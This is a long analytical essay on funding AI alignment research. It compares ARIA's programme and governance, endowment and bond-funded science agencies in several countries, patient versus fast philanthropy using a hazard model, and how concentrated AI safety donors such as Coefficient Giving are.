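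ARIA also changed course without dropping the people it had already funded. It left the tooling contracts unchanged and let the first industrial projects run to their planned end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 pieces of theoretical work, including Vanessa Kosoy's research on a learning theory for AI safety and projects by two independent researchers.

The applicants did less well. Some had spent months planning an organisation that now had no funder, and could not have known that the competition would end because of other companies' progress. Anyone considering building a research group around a future ARIA grant will remember this. ARIA's signed contracts hold, but its freedom to move quickly makes the plans it has not yet funded less dependable.

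The programme's purpose changed along with its budget. Dalrymple's original plan was a way to keep powerful AI within proven limits. The new one mostly uses AI to prove that software and machines are safe, which is valuable but further from alignment. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help the programme still depends on how aligned the systems are, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". No minister ordered the change in purpose. The Act protects against government pressure, but it does not hold an agency's own staff to their original goal.

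Companies had strong commercial reasons to build better machine learning, but much less reason to do the work that survived, which was to develop a common mathematical language for describing power grids, medical devices and neural networks. A funder can commit early to that kind of theory with less fear that someone else will overtake it. For machine learning, it makes sense to pay for a few months of planning before awarding the large grant, as ARIA did. Even the theorists have no ten-year commitment, however, because the whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, three and a half years after it started.

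### The chair's new job

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped set up what became the AI Security Institute, was ARIA's first chair. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* notes that he had also advised Keir Starmer on AI. On September 2, 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and would remain chair of ARIA.

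Officials had known since July 31, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister. They decided that Clifford could keep both jobs if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and if nobody could use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. ARIA also bought Anthropic's AI under a commercial licence. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Clifford had played no part in its discussions with ARIA and could not see them. ARIA's executives had handled them with help from outside lawyers.

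In a September 4 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the AI minister that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal.

Two days later, Clifford decided to resign. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while he presented the resignation as his own decision. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until November 6 so that ministers could look for a successor.

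McDonald replied to Onwurah on September 18 with stricter rules for those last weeks. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. He also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for handling conflicts. He described the original assessment but did not publish it, and he did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

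Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. A conflict of interest justifies safeguards but is not evidence that anyone influenced a grant.

Still, recusal was a poor fit for this job. It works well when a board member has a link to one applicant and can sit out one vote. But the chair of ARIA sets the board's priorities and appoints its chief executive, and much of the agency's research involves AI. Even if Clifford had missed every discussion of Anthropic, he would have had a large say over who ran a funder whose choices matter to the whole AI industry. He could not have done the job if he had recused himself from everything that affected AI.

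Parliament's scrutiny was quick once it began, but it depended on the job being announced. Onwurah had no power to dismiss Clifford, but he resigned within days of her letter. Officials had known about the job for 33 days before the public did, and during that time the department judged the conflict in private. Afterwards, the public could not use freedom of information law to request ARIA's own papers and check that the safeguards had worked. They had to rely on the word of ARIA, Anthropic and ministers, or wait for MPs or auditors to investigate.

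Parliament could easily narrow ARIA's exemption from freedom of information requests without giving ministers any say over research. For example, it could let people request records about conflicts of interest while keeping unfunded research ideas confidential. Publishing the safeguards when officials first agreed them would not have reduced ARIA's independence.

### California borrows the money

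ARIA's law lets politicians decide its income. Voters in California tried to secure a research funder's income also. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Three years later, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state sell $3 billion in bonds to create the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM).

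CIRM did not need the legislature to approve its research money each year. Legislators could not amend the measure for the first three years, and after that they needed 70% of the members of both chambers. This is much stronger protection than ARIA's, but state analysts expected interest to roughly double the cost of the bonds to taxpayers.

Lawsuits by opponents kept CIRM from selling its main bonds until 2007. A state loan and money from private donors kept it going in the meantime. In 2009 President Obama lifted Bush's restrictions, so the original reason for the agency largely disappeared while it still had most of its money to spend. The bonds had protected stem cell research from a hostile president, but they also committed California to funding the field after the restrictions were lifted. CIRM put more of its money into clinical trials over time.

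CIRM's results are respectable but fall short of what the 2004 campaign led many voters to expect. It helped pay for a gene therapy for babies born without a working immune system because they lack an enzyme. In trials in the United States and Britain, published in 2021, the treatment took hold in 48 of 50 children. It used the children's own blood stem cells rather than the embryonic cells that had prompted the campaign. By 2020 CIRM had funded dozens of clinical trials, but none had led to an approved stem cell treatment in general use. Sixteen years is not long in medicine, so the lack of an approved treatment is weak evidence that the money was wasted.

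The stronger criticism of CIRM concerned the people who awarded its grants. Proposition 71 reserved many of the 29 seats on CIRM's board for universities and research institutes, and most of its money went to similar institutions. Members recused themselves from votes on their own employers' applications. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded that this was not enough and recommended that most board members have no such ties. The board responded by having members from eligible institutions stop voting on any grants, though they kept their seats.

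An alignment funder would find it harder to avoid conflicts of interest on its board. California could have found more independent members because it had many biologists and several large universities, but few people qualified to judge alignment research have no ties to a likely applicant. The board could have a majority of non-specialists and leave scientific scoring to reviewers from outside the field's main institutions, though those reviewers might know less about the work.

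Bond money also runs out. CIRM stopped taking new applications in 2019 because it had nearly spent its $3 billion, and its future then depended on another vote. In November 2020 Californians approved a further $5.5 billion, but with only about 51% in favour. A small shift in public opinion could have ended the programme, just as a change of government can end an ordinary one. Still, the first vote had funded well over a decade of research before that risk arose, which is longer than any alignment grant described so far.

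### A fixed share of tax

The constitution of the Brazilian state of São Paulo guarantees funding for research. Since 1989 it has required the state to give its research foundation, FAPESP, 1% of its tax revenue, double the share set by an earlier constitution. FAPESP manages the money itself and funds every field of science. The law limits its administrative costs to 5% of its budget, which prevents it from spending its guaranteed income on a large bureaucracy.

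FAPESP is guaranteed a percentage of tax revenue, so it has less to spend in a recession. But a 5% fall in revenue cuts its funding by only 5%, and its managers can see this coming months ahead. Researchers who depend on Brazil's federal government have had much worse shocks. In 2017 the government froze 44% of the science ministry's budget. In 2021 Congress diverted around 90% of an extra 690 million reais that the ministry had been expecting, which left researchers without funding for grants they had already applied for.

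São Paulo's rule was stronger than earmarking alone because it required the state to transfer the money to a foundation that controlled its own spending. Brazil also has a federal science fund that receives fixed levies from industry, but for years governments collected the levies and left much of the money unspent to improve the public accounts. Congress banned this practice in 2021.

Even so, São Paulo's government found a way to challenge FAPESP's guaranteed income. An amendment to Brazil's federal constitution lets states release up to 30% of some earmarked revenue for other uses. In 2024 the government proposed budget rules for the following year that would have let it apply this to FAPESP. Under those rules, the foundation could have lost nearly a third of its guaranteed income without any change to the 1% share in the state constitution. Scientists and universities protested, and the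 government backed down and promised FAPESP its full share for 2025.

FAPESP had many supporters to call on because it funds medicine, agriculture and engineering as well as mathematics. A fund for alignment alone would have far fewer. It would probably be safer inside a general science funder with a constitutionally guaranteed income, but the guarantee would not cover alignment's share, and alignment researchers would have to compete with every other field for it.

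## Do endowments protect research, or is it better to spend now?

São Paulo's guarantee still depends on a tax that the state collects and hands over every year. An endowment receives its capital once, so it needs no yearly transfer or further approval from a legislature. But most of that capital stays invested in shares and bonds instead of paying for research.

### What $160 million buys

Suppose a donor had put $160 million, the full value of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, into an endowment. The trustees earn 6.5% a year while prices rise by 2.5%, which leaves a real return of about 4%. If they spend 4% of the capital each year, the rest of the return makes up for inflation, and the endowment can pay out $6.4 million a year in today's money indefinitely.

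Trustees who wanted to use the money sooner could spend $40 million a year until it ran out. If capital K earns a real return r and the trustees spend s a year, the money lasts −ln(1 − rK/s) ÷ ln(1 + r) years. With $160 million earning 4%, rK/s is 0.04 × 160 ÷ 40 = 0.16, so the money lasts about 4.4 years.

The second-lowest salary in Resolution's advertisement is $346,000. At that salary, an organisation with $6.4 million a year could pay 18 researchers and would have almost nothing left for computing. With $40 million a year, it could pay 60 and have about $19 million left over.

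Even the 18 jobs are secure only if researchers' pay rises no faster than other prices. If it rose 3 percentage points faster, trustees who wanted to keep the same team forever could spend only about 1% of the capital in the first year, or $1.6 million, which is enough for four people.

Markets also fall. If the endowment lost a quarter of its value, leaving $120 million, the trustees could keep spending $6.4 million a year, but at a 4% return the money would run out in about 35 years. Returning to 4% of the capital would mean cutting the budget to $4.8 million. Many trustees phase in such cuts by spending a share of the endowment's average value over several years. With a three-year average, the budget would fall to $5.9 million, then $5.3 million, then $4.8 million. Researchers would have more time to plan, but the total cut would be the same.

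A donor can restrict an endowment to one purpose, and the trustees must keep to it. This would stop them from moving alignment money to a more fashionable cause, but a narrow restriction could tie them to an approach that no longer makes sense. ARIA was free to drop the £18 million machine-learning grant from Safeguarded AI when companies' progress overtook it. Trustees bound to the original plan might have needed a court's permission to do the same.

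Whoever appoints the trustees can matter as much as the donor's instructions, as Swedish researchers found out in the 1990s.

### Sweden's foundations kept their money and lost their boards

In 1984 Sweden's Social Democratic government created the wage-earner funds, which used taxes on company profits to buy shares and had mostly trade unionists on their boards. Business leaders saw them as socialism by stealth. A centre-right government won power in 1991, abolished the funds and divided their money between research and venture capital. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, explains that the government did this partly to strengthen an economy in crisis and partly to scatter the money so widely that a later Social Democratic government could not bring the funds back.

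The government wanted to sell the assets by July 1994, a couple of months before the next election. State auditors later concluded that the rush cost SEK 3 billion, but rising share prices still left more to give away than ministers had expected. Research foundations received about SEK 10 billion in January 1994 and another SEK 8 billion later that year, the same total that KK-stiftelsen's *Förnyare i forskningslandskapet* (2019) gives. The largest, the Foundation for Strategic Research, got SEK 6 billion for medicine, engineering and natural science.

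Ministers set the foundations up under civil law, with charters that guaranteed their independence. The Social Democrats returned to power that autumn, looking for savings. *Shaping Strategic Research* (Benner and Sörlin, 2007) uses documents and more than fifty interviews to reconstruct what happened to the three largest foundations. The new government asked these foundations to make up for its cuts to other research funders, but they refused. The government then tried to take them back into public ownership and failed.

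The government found other ways to get what it wanted. It substantially cut public funding in fields close to the ones the foundations supported. The research councils together lost 8% of their money. Parliament also changed the foundations' legal status and let the state appoint their board members, and ministers used this power to intervene in decisions at two of the foundations.

The capital was therefore well protected, but the independence was not. A foundation could keep every krona while its field lost funding, because ministers treated its grants as a reason to spend less themselves. An alignment endowment would face the same danger if a government decided that rich donors were already funding the subject well enough.

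Relations improved after the 1998 election, as the economy grew and share prices rose. In 2000 the three foundations gave out about €160 million, more than the research councils did. By 2005 the foundations' giving had fallen to €110 million, while the councils had merged into one and more than doubled their budget to €290 million. For a few years, the endowments supported research that the state was paying less for. But Benner and Sörlin thought the foundations had changed Swedish universities only a little, partly because they provided less than a tenth of the country's research funding even at their peak, and partly because researchers expected them to spread their money evenly.

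The foundations were never meant to be permanent. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research (2014) published an assessment it had commissioned, which pointed out that the foundation's funds were finite and that the state would eventually have to take over. Good investment can still greatly increase what a finite fund can support. The Knowledge Foundation (KK-stiftelsen) started with SEK 3.6 billion and has since funded projects worth more than SEK 12 billion. It is subject to some outside checks because, under its published statutes, the National Audit Office may appoint an auditor and the foundation must send its annual report to the government.

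### Norway's fund existed mostly on paper

Norway's parliament created the Fund for Research and Innovation in 1999 to give research more stable, long-term funding than annual budgets could. By 2011 the fund held NOK 80 billion and produced about NOK 3.7 billion a year, 16% of the state's research spending, according to *Statsbudsjettet 2012* (2011), an analysis by the Norwegian research policy institute NIFU.

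The fund held deposits with the government instead of shares in companies. Each deposit earned the ten-year government bond rate, which was reset after ten years. Interest rates had fallen since the early deposits, and NOK 17 billion was due for a reset in 2012. Each percentage point drop in the rate would cost research NOK 170 million a year.

The government decided that income that fluctuated with interest rates was untenable for research, and it closed the fund. In its budget, the education and research ministry explained that the NOK 80 billion would return to the treasury and that ordinary appropriations would replace the income (Kunnskapsdepartementet, 2011). The state's debts and assets would each fall by NOK 80 billion, freeing no cash for other spending. The government had been paying interest to itself and could stop by changing the budget.

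NIFU saw a paradox in this, because ministers were returning research to the annual budget for the sake of predictability, the same reason their predecessors had given for taking it out.

Ministers had already diverted much of the fund's income to other uses. In 2004 an earlier government spent a third of it on a reform of higher education. From 2007 the government that later wound up the fund also used the income to pay part of Norway's membership fee for the European Union's research programme, and by 2011 such international fees took more than NOK 700 million. Less than a third of the income was still going to the purposes for which parliament had created the fund.

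Researchers lost little money at first because the new appropriations roughly matched the fund's old income. The line for overall research priorities was NOK 60 million smaller, though, because the government also ended a scheme that topped up private donations. The ministry reasonably argued that ordinary appropriations would rise with wages and prices, while the fund's interest did not. But the new money had to compete with other spending in every budget. The research council, Forskningsrådet, urged the government to make the replacement large enough and to reserve it for national priorities that no single ministry would pay for.

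### Canada paid in advance

Starting in the financial year 1996/97, Canada's government paid more than C$9 billion to independent foundations for research, scholarships and other purposes, years before the foundations needed it. By March 2004, they still held nearly C$7.7 billion in bank accounts and investments, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Accountability of Foundations* (2005).

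The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment and laboratories, had received C$3.65 billion. It had paid out C$1.23 billion, promised a further C$1.53 billion and earned C$740 million in interest. Most of the foundations could spend their capital, so they were more like very large upfront grants than perpetual endowments.

This gave researchers a secure source of grants but left Parliament with very little control. The Auditor General of Canada (2002) titled a chapter on the subject "Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach". In 2005 she found that Parliament still received no audits of whether the foundations spent the money well, and that ministers had no proper way to change a foundation's task if circumstances changed. Some departments learned how much a foundation would get only when the budget became public.

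She also suspected that bookkeeping had influenced the design. The government recorded each payment as spending in the year it was made, which reduced that year's reported surplus. It could do this only if the foundations were outside its control.

The Auditor General's report took no view on whether foundations were a good idea and did not accuse their managers of wasting money. The Government of Canada rejected her conclusion that progress had been unsatisfactory, because the foundations already published audited accounts and commissioned independent evaluations. But it gave way on the main point, noting in a reply to MPs that a new law allowed her to examine the foundations' performance. It also insisted that they should stay independent. She later told a parliamentary committee that her concerns were largely addressed (testimony on openparliament.ca).

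So Parliament got better information without deciding who received grants. Alignment donors could copy this cheaply by inviting an outside auditor to publish a report on what their money achieved.

A later Canadian government could still attach new conditions whenever a foundation wanted more money, and the government had already widened the rules on eligible projects this way at two foundations. It had much less influence over a foundation that had received all its money and wanted no more, although most funding agreements let the minister recover unspent money if a foundation closed.

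### Japan borrowed its endowment

Japan's government created a ¥10 trillion university fund because its universities had little capital. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Annual Report 2023* put the University of Tokyo's endowment at about ¥20 billion and Oxford's at ¥800 billion. The agency invests the fund and pays grants only from the gains, up to ¥300 billion a year.

The government lent the fund about 89% of its original money, so at the start, a fall of just over 11% in the value of its investments would have left it owing more than it owned. Its managers therefore began cautiously, with more bonds and fewer shares than they plan to hold eventually. They still lost about ¥60 billion in the first full year, when share and bond prices fell together.

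Market conditions have since been much better. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *FY2025 Annual Report* gives a return of 10.7% for the year to March 2026 and total investments of ¥12.25 trillion. If the fund still owes the original ¥8.89 trillion, its investments could now fall by about 27% before they were worth less than its debt.

Universities and doctoral students waited two years for the first grants, and by March 2026 they had received ¥78.7 billion. That averages about 0.3% of the fund a year over two years, far below its eventual target of 3%. A large endowment can take a long time to become useful if its managers must first build a safety margin.

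The fund also has little political protection. The education minister sets its investment guidelines and approves the agency's policy, and a government meeting sets the total for grants each year. Loans let a government build a large endowment without a large expense in its budget, but the government remains the fund's creditor and can set stricter terms if it fears losing its money.

### Taxing the returns

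American universities own their endowments, but Congress can still tax the income. On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a law that raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from a flat 1.4% to as much as 8%. The new rate is 4% for endowments between $750,000 and $2 million per student and 8% above that, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt, according to Dean Dorton's *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Impacts College Endowment Taxes*.

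An 8% tax reduces what an endowment can safely spend by more than 8%, because it also applies to the part of the return that only makes up for inflation. In the $160 million example, the trustees earn $10.4 million before inflation. If all of it were taxable each year, they would owe about $830,000, and the sustainable budget would fall from $6.4 million to about $5.6 million, or 13%.

The House of Representatives had passed a top rate of 21% (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025), which would have cut the budget to $4.2 million on the same assumptions. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expected 20 universities to pay $1.7 billion in 2026 and $2.5 billion by 2030 under the final law.

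The tax would not apply to a separate alignment foundation, but it reduces what rich universities can spend on researchers in every subject, and it may hurt students too. In *The OBBBA Higher Education Endowment Tax Could Divert Colleges From Their Core Mission*, Steuerle, Baum and Manny warned that the House's version would leave less money for education and encourage universities to look for ways to avoid the tax.

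An endowment is only partly independent of Congress, which can tax it, but the tax is a smaller threat than losing an appropriation. Even at a 21% rate, the endowment in the example would keep about two thirds of its spending power, whereas a legislature can eliminate an annual grant entirely.

### The case for waiting

An endowment can also suit a donor who isn't worried about politicians but thinks money will do more good later. The economist Philip Trammell calls this patient philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* starts from compound growth, which at 5% a year turns $1,000 into about $17 million in 200 years. At a 4% real return, the $160 million in the example would grow to about $350 million in 20 years.

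Later donors will probably also know more. A donor choosing among alignment methods in 2018 could not have known about the flaw in debate, one of those methods, that Beth Barnes's experiments exposed two years later. But those experiments happened because somebody funded them, and if every donor had waited for better evidence, nobody would have produced it.

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) argues that a patient donor must consider how their own spending changes what others spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who support the same cause but care to different degrees about benefits far in the future. In the simplest cases, the less patient donors do all the early spending and the most patient ones spend nothing until later.

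For alignment, this would mean that a patient donor should hold back while Coefficient Giving spends heavily. The patient donor's money would grow in the meantime and be available if enthusiasm faded or an early approach failed.

Trammell has very long waits in mind, though. Answering a question about *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he suggested that a perfectly patient donor who shared a narrow cause with one ordinary donor of the same size might start spending after about fifty years. For a cause as broad as raising everyone's consumption, the wait might be a thousand years. He accepted that such a fund would probably not last long enough to spend its money, but thought the small chance of an enormous benefit could still justify it.

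Yarrow Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) argues that a foundation does not have to be the one to invest. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today and they put it in an index fund earning 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion after a century, as much as the foundation would have had. Alignment researchers cannot save their grants for a century, but their work can also compound. If each experienced researcher could train one more every five years, their number would grow by about 15% a year, much faster than the endowment's 7%.

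The best reason to give an alignment group an endowment is independence, and this reason applies even if the donor cares little about the distant future. A group that never has to ask for its funding to be renewed can report that a popular method does not work, or criticise the company whose shares made its donor rich. It can also pay a theorist to spend a year on a definition that ends up being discarded. These benefits start immediately and do not depend on compound growth.

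### The case for speed

Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it was spending faster because AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects it sooner than before, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

The second reason would hold even if AI progress slowed. Coefficient Giving expects new donors to bring a lot of money into the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. A grant now is therefore worth more to them than the same grant in two years. With a 4% return, a donor who waited two years could give about 8% more, so giving now is better if an organisation would benefit more from the original grant today than from the larger one later. That is probably true of a group that could use those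 two years to recruit a team.

The expected wave of donations also weakens Trammell's argument for saving in this case. A patient donor gains by saving for a time when others have stopped giving. If others are about to give much more, money is scarcer now than it will be later.

One of Coefficient Giving's AI teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others plan for a range of possible dates. Its head of grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worthwhile even if powerful AI took much longer.

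### What a deadline does to the arithmetic

Suppose there is a constant risk, which economists call a hazard, that further alignment research will come too late, perhaps because somebody builds a dangerous system that people can no longer correct. If the hazard is 20% a year, the deadline is five years away on average, but it could come next month or in fifteen years.

The perpetual endowment pays $6.4 million a year for an average of five years, so it delivers an expected $32 million in time, or 20% of the original $160 million. If a fund spends s a year for T years and the hazard is h, the expected amount delivered in time is (s/h) × (1 − e^(−hT)). For the plan that spends $40 million a year for 4.4 years, this gives about $117 million, or 73%.

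A plan that spends all the money over ten years falls in between. It can afford about $19.7 million a year.

| Yearly hazard | Perpetual endowment | Ten-year plan | 4.4-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 53% | 73% |
| 10% | 40% | 78% | 89% |
| 4% | 100% | 101% | 101% |
| 2% | 200% | 112% | 105% |

*Expected spending before the deadline, in today's money, as a share of the original capital*

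At a 2% hazard, meaning a 2% chance each year that it becomes too late for the money to help, fifty years remain on average, and the endowment delivers almost twice as much as the fast plan. The plans break even when the hazard is about equal to the real return. Holding a dollar for another year earns 4% but risks spending it too late, so waiting is better only if the return is higher than the hazard.

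Most donors do not know the hazard, but uncertainty about AI timelines is not automatically a reason to spend quickly. A donor who thought hazards of 20% and 2% equally likely would expect the endowment to deliver 110% of its capital in time and the fast plan only 89%. By this measure, the fast plan is better only if the donor is more than about 64% sure of the higher hazard.

But the endowment's lead depends entirely on money it would spend decades from now. Even at a 2% hazard, it would need 37 years to overtake the fast plan. If the donor counted only the next 30 years, the endowment would deliver 90% at the lower hazard and the fast plan 105%, so the fast plan would deliver more at both hazard rates. Supporters of a perpetual alignment endowment therefore need to explain why alignment grants in the 2060s would matter. By then, governments and companies may be spending far more on the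 problem, or it may no longer exist in its present form.

The model also assumes that a group can use $40 million as effectively in its first year as in its fourth. Resolution acknowledges that there is a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new teams and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. Suppose the group could sensibly spend only $10 million in the first year, $20 million in the second and $30 million in the third before reaching $40 million. The money would last a little over six years, and at a 20% hazard about 59% would arrive in time, which is less than 73% but almost three times the endowment's share. Spending faster than the group can hire would raise the percentage but waste the money.

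The model's other omissions could favor either endowing or spending now. It assumes that every dollar spent before the deadline is equally useful, but early results may guide all later work, and later researchers may have better tools. It assigns no value to research that helps people cope after the deadline. It also leaves out the independence that an endowed group has from the start, which may justify somewhat slower progress if the alternative is a donor who wants good news.

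### When AI does the research

Resolution hopes to do much more research each year by having AI systems write proofs and run experiments. Its founders think this became realistic after coding systems improved rapidly in late 2025 and AI began settling open problems in mathematics, but they are "not confident that automation will work in time". AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorem to prove or which experiment to run, and their mistakes in these choices are hard to catch.

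How much automation shortens the work depends on what people still have to do. If an agenda would take eight years without AI, and AI did half of the work ten times faster while people did the rest at their usual speed, it would take 4.4 years, about as long as $160 million lasts at $40 million a year. Even if AI did its half a thousand times faster, the agenda would still take more than four years. Some theorems may take much less time, but nobody can test a method on the strongest future systems until those systems exist.

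Faster research does not necessarily give a donor more time to decide, because the same progress that lets AI help with proofs may also bring the deadline closer. If that progress doubled the speed of research but halved the expected time before the deadline, a team would expect to finish no more work than it would have otherwise.

Automation also changes what the money buys. Resolution set out to raise between $100 million and $150 million, and is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that many automated investigations can run in parallel. Salaries for its planned staff of 40 to 80 could not use up the larger sum, so most of it would have to go to computing. The president of the Japan Science and Technology Agency writes that some laboratories in other sciences already pay more than ¥10 million a year for commercial AI, and that differences in wealth now lead directly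 to differences in computing power.

This could be a reason to spend quickly on people and more slowly on computing. At a 20% hazard, a dollar that a funder keeps for a year is worth about 85 cents, even after earning 4%. If the price of a given amount of AI research work falls by more than 15% over that year, the dollar will buy more than it does today. But a researcher whom nobody hires this year loses experience that a lower salary next year would not make up for.

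Waiting to buy computing saves less than it appears to if researchers always need the newest and most expensive model, or if they need this year's results to decide what to try next. A team with no computing would learn nothing while it waited. A funder could promise salaries for several years and release the computing money in stages, as Coefficient Giving partly did when it made some of Resolution's grant depend on computing needs.

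If AI suddenly became good enough to carry out years of alignment research for $100 million, the trustees of a strict $160 million endowment would be allowed to spend only $6.4 million. The donor could avoid this by letting them spend the capital in an emergency, but the trustees would then have to recognise the right moment, and nobody could force them to act before it passed.

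## How dependable is philanthropy when a few donors supply most of the money?

Most private money for alignment comes from living donors and the grantmakers who work for them. Unlike the trustees of an endowment, these donors have no duty to preserve their capital, so they can fund a promising agenda as soon as they hear about it. They can also change their minds or lose their fortunes. Because the field has so few large donors, one donor's financial losses could leave dozens of research groups short of money.

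### Who pays

Manifund, a platform that publicly raises money for projects, lists the main funders of AI safety, a field that includes alignment and related work in security, policy and training. These were its figures on November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
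| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10 million |
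| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money listed for 2025, and on these figures it will supply about 54% in 2026.

Both percentages are rough. Some money is counted twice because some funders on the list give to or through others. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, for example, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Most of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. The totals also include some spending on other risks or causes. About $85 million of Coefficient Giving's $409 million came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare. With Coefficient Giving's own narrower figure of $351 million,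 its share of the 2025 total would be 69%.

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share to 54% in 2026 depends heavily on two funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, stated its $200 million target on a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Coefficient Giving's share would be 68% without the OpenAI Foundation's money and with Longview giving only what it gave in 2025.

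Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For the thirteen funders in the table, that number is 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

Donors are even more concentrated. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. The fund recommended almost exactly that amount in total in 2025, so nearly all of its growth came from Moskovitz. Both men also agreed to back Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share the cost of grants. BlueDot, which makes small grants to individuals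 and new projects, has a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can still apply to these other funders, where different people will judge the proposal. But if Moskovitz and Tuna gave less, several of them would shrink at the same time.

### A long commitment from one funder

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety. The grant suits long-horizon research unusually well because none of the money depends on results, such as a successful proof.

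The announcement gives no end date, but the money should outlast an ordinary grant cycle. If Resolution gradually increases its spending to $40 million a year, as in the earlier example, even the $108 million base would last a little over four years.

Finding the next grant could be much harder. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to attract others once it has shown that partly automated research works. If it finds mostly obstacles, new donors may be less willing to count them as results. Few donors could take over the whole cost anyway. Apart from Coefficient Giving, Longview was the only funder on Manifund's list that gave at least $40 million to the entire field in 2025.

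The grant also adds less research than its size suggests, because some of the team would otherwise have been working on alignment at the AI Security Institute. Those researchers now depend on one private funder instead of British ministers. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, so it will do little to train replacements itself. A small part of the base sum is for grants to other groups, which could help.

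The grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI have fixed terms. Redwood, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, will receive more than $35 million a year for two years. Epoch, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive about $23 million a year for three years. In total, Epoch's grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so when the grant ends it will have far more salaries to pay than its income before the expansion would cover.

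Nobody yet knows how Coefficient Giving will treat a large grantee whose work disappoints, because its recent large grants are too new to show what happens at renewal. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed slightly more to AI safety than in all of 2025.

The same donors have made longer public commitments in global health. Reid (2026) announced on November 30, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide $4.5 billion over three years for work recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people. The total includes $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. In its September account of its AI safety plans, Coefficient Giving gave a total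 only for 2026. A similar multi-year commitment to alignment, even without named recipients, would help research groups judge whether there will be money for a second grant.

### How private funding has failed

The worst failure so far came from a donor who wanted to give large sums quickly. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with AI safety among its priorities. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

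Some groups also returned money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company reclaim certain payments, including some gifts, from the two years before it failed. FTX's new managers sought money back from several charities. The Alignment Research Center returned a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent body of several charities, agreed to pay almost $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. Upfront payment therefore protects researchers much less from a donor's bankruptcy than from a donor's change of mind.

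In 2024 Good Ventures decided to withdraw from a handful of areas, including research on whether AI systems could have moral status. Its donors still had money, and these areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving, but losing that support can severely damage a small field. Other funders have since covered part of the gap. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, includes AI welfare among its priorities, and Longview has run a private fund for the subject.

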